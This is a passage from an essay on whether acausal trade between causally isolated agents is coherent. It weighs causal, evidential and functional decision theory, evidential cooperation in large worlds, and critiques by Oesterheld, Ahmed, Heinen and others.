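Premise 2 leaves out this last possibility. An almanac from last year gives the time of this year's solar eclipse. Neither can influence the other, but if the moon had been moving slightly more slowly, both the eclipse and the time in the almanac would have been later.

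A shared past can even make cooperation possible between agents who follow causal decision theory (CDT). Oesterheld describes a variant of Hofstadter's game in which a completely trustworthy being tells a player that it will make 19 copies of her tonight and have all 20 play tomorrow. Each player can give $2,000 to every other player or take $5,000 for herself. Tomorrow, none of the players will be able to influence the others, so a player who follows CDT and doesn't care about her copies would take the $5,000. But today she can still influence what all of them will do by committing herself to give, using a book on self-hypnosis that the being has left her. If the commitment holds, every player gets $38,000 instead of $5,000.

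The players are isolated in both directions and still benefit each other, because the original player had causal reasons to commit to doing so. T and S can use this method only if they share an origin and one of their common ancestors thought of it. Oesterheld notes that the commitment affects only copies made afterwards. It would work between future quantum branches of the same agent, but not with agents who already exist elsewhere.

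For strangers, the main reply to premise 2 comes from evidential decision theory (EDT). T wrongly assumed that S was just as likely to deliver whether or not T did. If T and S reason alike, T's keeping the deal is evidence that S keeps it too, even if nothing travels between them.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), the two agents are linked by a procedure that runs in both places. If S forecasts T's decision by working through T's reasoning, the forecast and the decision both come from the same calculation, so T should choose as if settling both. One contributor to LessWrong goes further and treats causation as a special case of such dependence. On this view, physical things depend on each other by interacting, much as a calculator's display depends on arithmetic, and "acausal" is a poor term because it defines the general idea by the absence of one special case. Someone who holds this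 view will object that premise 2 treats causal dependence as the only kind, when it is just the most common.

None of this helps T if S's forecast would be the same whatever T did. T should then cheat under EDT and FDT as well. So "I benefit anyway" is a decisive objection when S's forecast doesn't depend on what T does, but it doesn't show that this is always the case.

### The causal theorist's answer

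A defender of CDT can grant that T's choice is evidence about S's but deny that this gives T a reason to act. Oesterheld discusses a variant of the smoking lesion, devised by Yudkowsky, that seems to support this view. A gene makes people want to chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses, but chewing gum offers some protection against the abscesses. Someone who gives up gum because chewing it is evidence of having the gene makes herself worse off. To a causal theorist, T makes the same mistake when it builds archives because cheating would be evidence that S cheats too.

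Oesterheld replies that the two correlations differ in kind, because the gene causes the chewing, whereas similar agents choose alike because they reason in similar ways. Several theories therefore recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with a near-copy. This is a good reply for agents who do reason alike. It gives less support to trade based on a common origin, because a tendency that two civilisations inherited from similar beginnings looks rather like the gene.

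An example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed favours the other side. Someone offers you a choice between two bets on a proposition. Bet 1 wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. The proposition is that the past state of the world would cause you to take Bet 2. Bet 1 pays more in either case, and you can't influence the past, so Ahmed argues that CDT recommends Bet 1. But everyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1, and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1. Some defenders of CDT doubt that this is a genuine decision problem, or think that CDT can recommend Bet 2 after all. If Ahmed is right, though, a correlation with something you can't influence is sometimes a reason to act.

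T might be unsure whether correlations of this kind are reasons. Suppose it gives probability c to the view that they are, and thinks S is certain to match its choice. T gives up 1 unit on average by keeping the deal and gains 5 if that view is correct, so keeping it is worthwhile when c is above 20%. With 1,000 partners, each only one percentage point likelier to deliver if T does, the expected gain if the view is correct is 50 units, so c only has to exceed 2% (leaving aside the effect on agents who share T's aims). Philosophers call this the evidentialist's wager. It assumes that a unit counts for the same amount under both theories. It also means T can end up acting on a view it thinks is almost certainly wrong, which some advocates of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) admit is uncomfortable. They reply that nobody should be that confident in CDT.

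### Whether the argument also defeats one-way trade

Ahmed's bet involves only one-way isolation, since the past influences the person betting. So the dispute over correlation already arises with one-way isolation, which is a problem for the commenter, who wants to keep one-way trade.

When the student leaves an apple and the descendant sees it, her donation can depend on his apple. For a trade, his apple must also depend on her donation, but she can't influence him. If an act can depend only on what influences it, his apple can't depend on her donation, and one-way trade is nonsense too. The commenter has to explain why influence in one direction is enough for dependence in both.

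The commenter could count the student's forecast of the donor's choice as dependence. But T and S can make forecasts too, so the commenter would have to add that theirs are worthless. The best defense of this is that a forecast needs evidence, which has to arrive by some causal route. That is plausible, but the student's evidence comes from records of the donor's ancestors, who influenced both donor and student, and not from any ability to influence the donor. Their shared past helps him, and agents in two-way isolation can also share a past, as copies in different quantum branches do.

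This addition changes the claim to a more defensible one, that trade fails between agents with no shared past. The new claim would allow trade between branches and between most pairs of civilisations in our part of the universe, and rule it out only for extremely distant regions and for universes with separate origins.

Under EDT, nearly the opposite of the commenter's claim is true. The one-way deal fails because the donor has already seen the apple when she decides whether to pay, whereas in the two-way deal neither T nor S ever sees what the other did. A participant in the discussion under *Help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work* argued similarly that agents in separate universes can't wait for each other to comply and then cheat, because their actions have no order in time. An agent who follows EDT might therefore keep a two-way deal and break a one-way deal with the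 same partner.

One-way isolation does have an advantage, because only the donor has to act without an ordinary causal reason. Suppose 60% of agents are willing to do that, and nothing else prevents a deal. A one-way deal between two agents picked at random then has a 60% chance of working, while a two-way deal has a 36% chance because both agents must be willing. Two-way trade would be less common but still coherent.

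### Exact duplicates

The argument is weakest when T and S are exact duplicates, because they are practically certain to make the same choice. T could know that S is a duplicate if someone T trusts made the copies and told T about them. T might also infer that a large enough universe contains a duplicate of it somewhere, without knowing where.

But duplicates rarely have anything to trade. In Treutlein's model, agents who are certain that everyone else is of their own type can't gain from trade. Two selfish copies in neighbouring rooms can still trade by sending each other money, because each wants it in its own account, but they are only temporarily isolated. Armstrong found that a simple method of his for breaking up acausal trade works on copies in different universes but fails on copies in neighbouring rooms, which will interact afterwards.

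Permanently isolated duplicates can trade if each wants something to exist anywhere except at home. Suppose each would gain 5 units from a huge monument in the other's region and lose 2 from one in its own. If both build, each gains 3, and if neither does, each gains nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma under complete two-way isolation, and each can be certain the other will match its choice. Anyone who thinks a duplicate should cooperate has to reject the commenter's claim here. A causal theorist will say that neither should build, and that each will then miss out on 3 units.

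### Civilisations that evolved alike

Now suppose T and S are different civilisations that live under the same physical laws and whose ancestors faced similar pressures. They could want different things, which would make trade worthwhile. If their decisions are correlated, it matters a great deal whether this is because evolution gave them similar temperaments or because they follow similar reasoning.

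Suppose evolution makes some civilisations trusting, and T and S evolved so similarly that either both are trusting or neither is, with equal probability. Trusting civilisations keep their deals 80% of the time, and others keep theirs 20% of the time. If T knows nothing about its own temperament, keeping the deal raises its estimate of the chance that S will too to 68%, and cheating lowers it to 32%. This difference of 36 percentage points exceeds the 20 that T needs before it learns its region.

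But if T examines itself and finds that it is trusting, it should expect S to deliver with 80% probability whatever T now decides. The difference falls to zero, and T benefits anyway. Oesterheld compares this to wet grass, which is normally a sign of rain, but not to someone who knows that a sprinkler has just watered the lawn. T's temperament explains its choice as the sprinkler explains the wet grass, so T learns nothing more about S from the choice.

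T can't bypass its own reasoning in the same way. It doesn't know what it will conclude until it has finished thinking, and if S is weighing the same considerations, T's conclusion is still evidence about S's. Similar civilisations can therefore use only the part of their correlation that depends on reasoning they have not completed.

T can't measure this part by collecting statistics. Oesterheld points out that if two similar agents repeatedly made the same decision, the record would show no correlation, because neither decision ever varied. The correlation exists in T's beliefs, as the difference between what T should expect of S if T learns that T itself will keep the deal and what it should expect if it learns that it will cheat. FDT has a related gap. Its recommendation for exact copies is clear, but there is no agreed way to extend it to agents whose procedures only partly match. Ebtekar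 asks how much correlation a successful theory would assign between agents who often meet clones of themselves with small mutations, and doesn't have an answer.

T does have some evidence about how similar S might be. One participant in the discussion that Ebtekar started suggests surveying the technological species within reach and extrapolating to those beyond it. Another, who called trade under two-way isolation "pretty fraught", had already objected that we don't know how far the universe extends beyond our view, what shape it has or even whether its laws are the same there. This objection seems too pessimistic about places just over the horizon, which probably resemble the places we can see. Similarity is even easier to judge for quantum branches that split recently, because T knows exactly what they started from.

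### Agents with nothing in common but logic

If S lives in a universe with different laws and no common origin, T has no shared past to draw on. Fox suggests that it may be enough for T to know that S is a powerful optimiser with a particular goal. Each agent then looks for the best algorithm for getting what it wants. If cheating were best for one, it would be best for the other too, and both would do badly.

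This argument assumes that S and T reason similarly. If S's reasoning is nothing like T's, T learns nothing about S by concluding that it should deliver. T also can't create a correlation by deciding to have one. Oesterheld gives the example of an agent that commits itself to output the hundredth digit of pi. The agent can't then make that digit 6 by outputting 6.

A LessWrong contributor makes the more promising suggestion that agents could coordinate through a contract that is itself a computation whose results guide their actions. T and S might each run the same rule for sharing gains. Because mathematics is the same in both universes, the rule would give them the same answer even if they differed in every other way. The contract could also take account of who had signed it, so that cheats got nothing. T would still need some reason to think that S had chosen the same contract, and its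 only evidence is that some rules stand out more than others.

In *Universes Out of Sync*, Heinen (2022) argues that trade between closed universes is impossible however well the agents simulate each other. He is criticising an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander in which AIs in separate universes negotiate through simulations and end up merging their values. Heinen reasons that a perfect simulation would be exactly like a real universe, and that because real universes can't communicate, a host couldn't observe its own simulation. But T's simulation is a copy of S's universe that runs on T's hardware, so T can observe it, just as someone can read a perfect copy of a letter while the original is locked in another person's safe.

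Heinen's case against imperfect simulations is stronger. Small errors would grow until the simulation no longer matched the real universe, and T couldn't detect the mismatch. A simpler agent simulating a more complex one would also fall behind. The agents could prevent this by agreeing to limit their complexity, but they would need acausal trade to reach that agreement. These are good reasons to doubt that T and S could negotiate move by move. They don't rule out rougher predictions, just as we can predict that summer will be warmer than winter without forecasting each day's weather. T mainly needs to predict whether S delivers to agents that deliver.

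T also has to decide which universes to consider. It could give more weight to those with simpler laws, but Ebtekar objects that how simple something looks depends on the computer used to describe it, and our choice of computer depends on our own physics. One reply is that T could accept this bias and trade mostly with universes that look simple from its own. That would make the problem easier, but largely because most of T's partners would then have physics like its own.

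The search might be hopeless in any case. One participant in the same discussion argued that there are more possible agents than atom-femtoseconds in the universe, so devoting even one atom to a particular agent for one femtosecond would give that agent far too much attention. As a rough check, our observable universe has 10^80 atoms and is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old, so it has had about 4 × 10^112 atom-femtoseconds so far, and there are more possible 375-bit programs than that.

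This critic also argued that trade would make sense only if the number of plausible sets of goals were intermediate, perhaps 10 to 10^30. If intelligent agents can have almost any goal, the favours they would ask for are so varied that any agent would give T practically no attention. If they all end up wanting much the same things, they have no need to trade.

A defender replied that T only has to find suitable partners, not deal with the whole multiverse. T can ignore agents whose wishes it couldn't fulfil under its own physics. It can also group the others, because agents who each want a different and very precise arrangement of molecules might all be fairly content with a lot of granite spheres. Another person imagined a 20% chance that a fifth of the multiverse consists of just 100 deterministic universes, each able to produce life and simple enough to simulate. T could then search all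 of them. This example shows that trade across different physics is conceivable, but T would need evidence that the list is that short.

Some people have also considered deals with worlds where logic is different. One of them, who is otherwise sympathetic to acausal trade, admitted having no idea how to please whoever runs a world where 2 + 2 = 5.

### Where people disagree

Most of the disagreement is about premise 2:

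| Position | One-way trade | Two-way trade | Premise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only causal reasons count | Fails | Fails | Accepts a stricter version |
| Trade fails only under two-way isolation | Can work | Fails | Accepts it as written |
| Enough correlation makes trade possible | Can work | Can work | Rejects it |
| Trade is possible but may be negligible | Can work | Can work, perhaps too rarely to matter | Rejects it |

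It is consistent to hold that only causal reasons count, so that an agent has a reason to deliver only if delivering can influence what the other side does. On this view, one-way trade also fails unless the second agent to act has an ordinary motive such as gratitude. Not everyone who defends a version of CDT draws this conclusion. Treutlein lists some variants of CDT among the theories that recommend cooperating with an identical agent.

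The commenter's position is the hardest to defend. If the donor has a reason to pay for an apple she has already received, then an agent can have a reason to act without influencing what it hopes to get. It is difficult to see why T and S could never have such a reason.

Oesterheld and Treutlein reject premise 2. Oesterheld also relaxes premise 1, since in ECL an agent can help someone who will never help it. Neither thinks cooperation is guaranteed. Oesterheld wouldn't treat his own choice in Hofstadter's game as near-conclusive evidence of what the other players choose, and he applies the idea to the universe as a whole because the conditions it requires usually aren't met on Earth. He thinks the benefits are large if there are enough correlated agents. He has estimated in conversation that acting on ECL is worth as much to him as having 1.5 to 5 times the resources.

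Armstrong worries more about whether the trade would amount to much. He expected subtle theoretical problems when he began studying it, but found mostly practical ones. Agents may be too unusual to predict, may have incompatible aims or ideas of fairness, or may have designers who deliberately made them unwilling to trade. There may be so many potential partners that a lot of trade happens anyway, but he warns that all of them exist only in the heads of those who imagine them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists years of work on ECL, including some of the organisation's own, but notes that the subject is not currently one of its research priorities. It gives no reason, so this is only a weak sign of doubt.

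One sceptic has proposed studying the question by taking every program in some simple language and counting how many manage to trade, rather than starting with agents chosen because they would cooperate. The successful traders might be vastly outnumbered by programs that reasoned incorrectly and are holding up their side of bargains with partners who don't exist. Under two-way isolation, such a program would never receive any evidence of its mistake.
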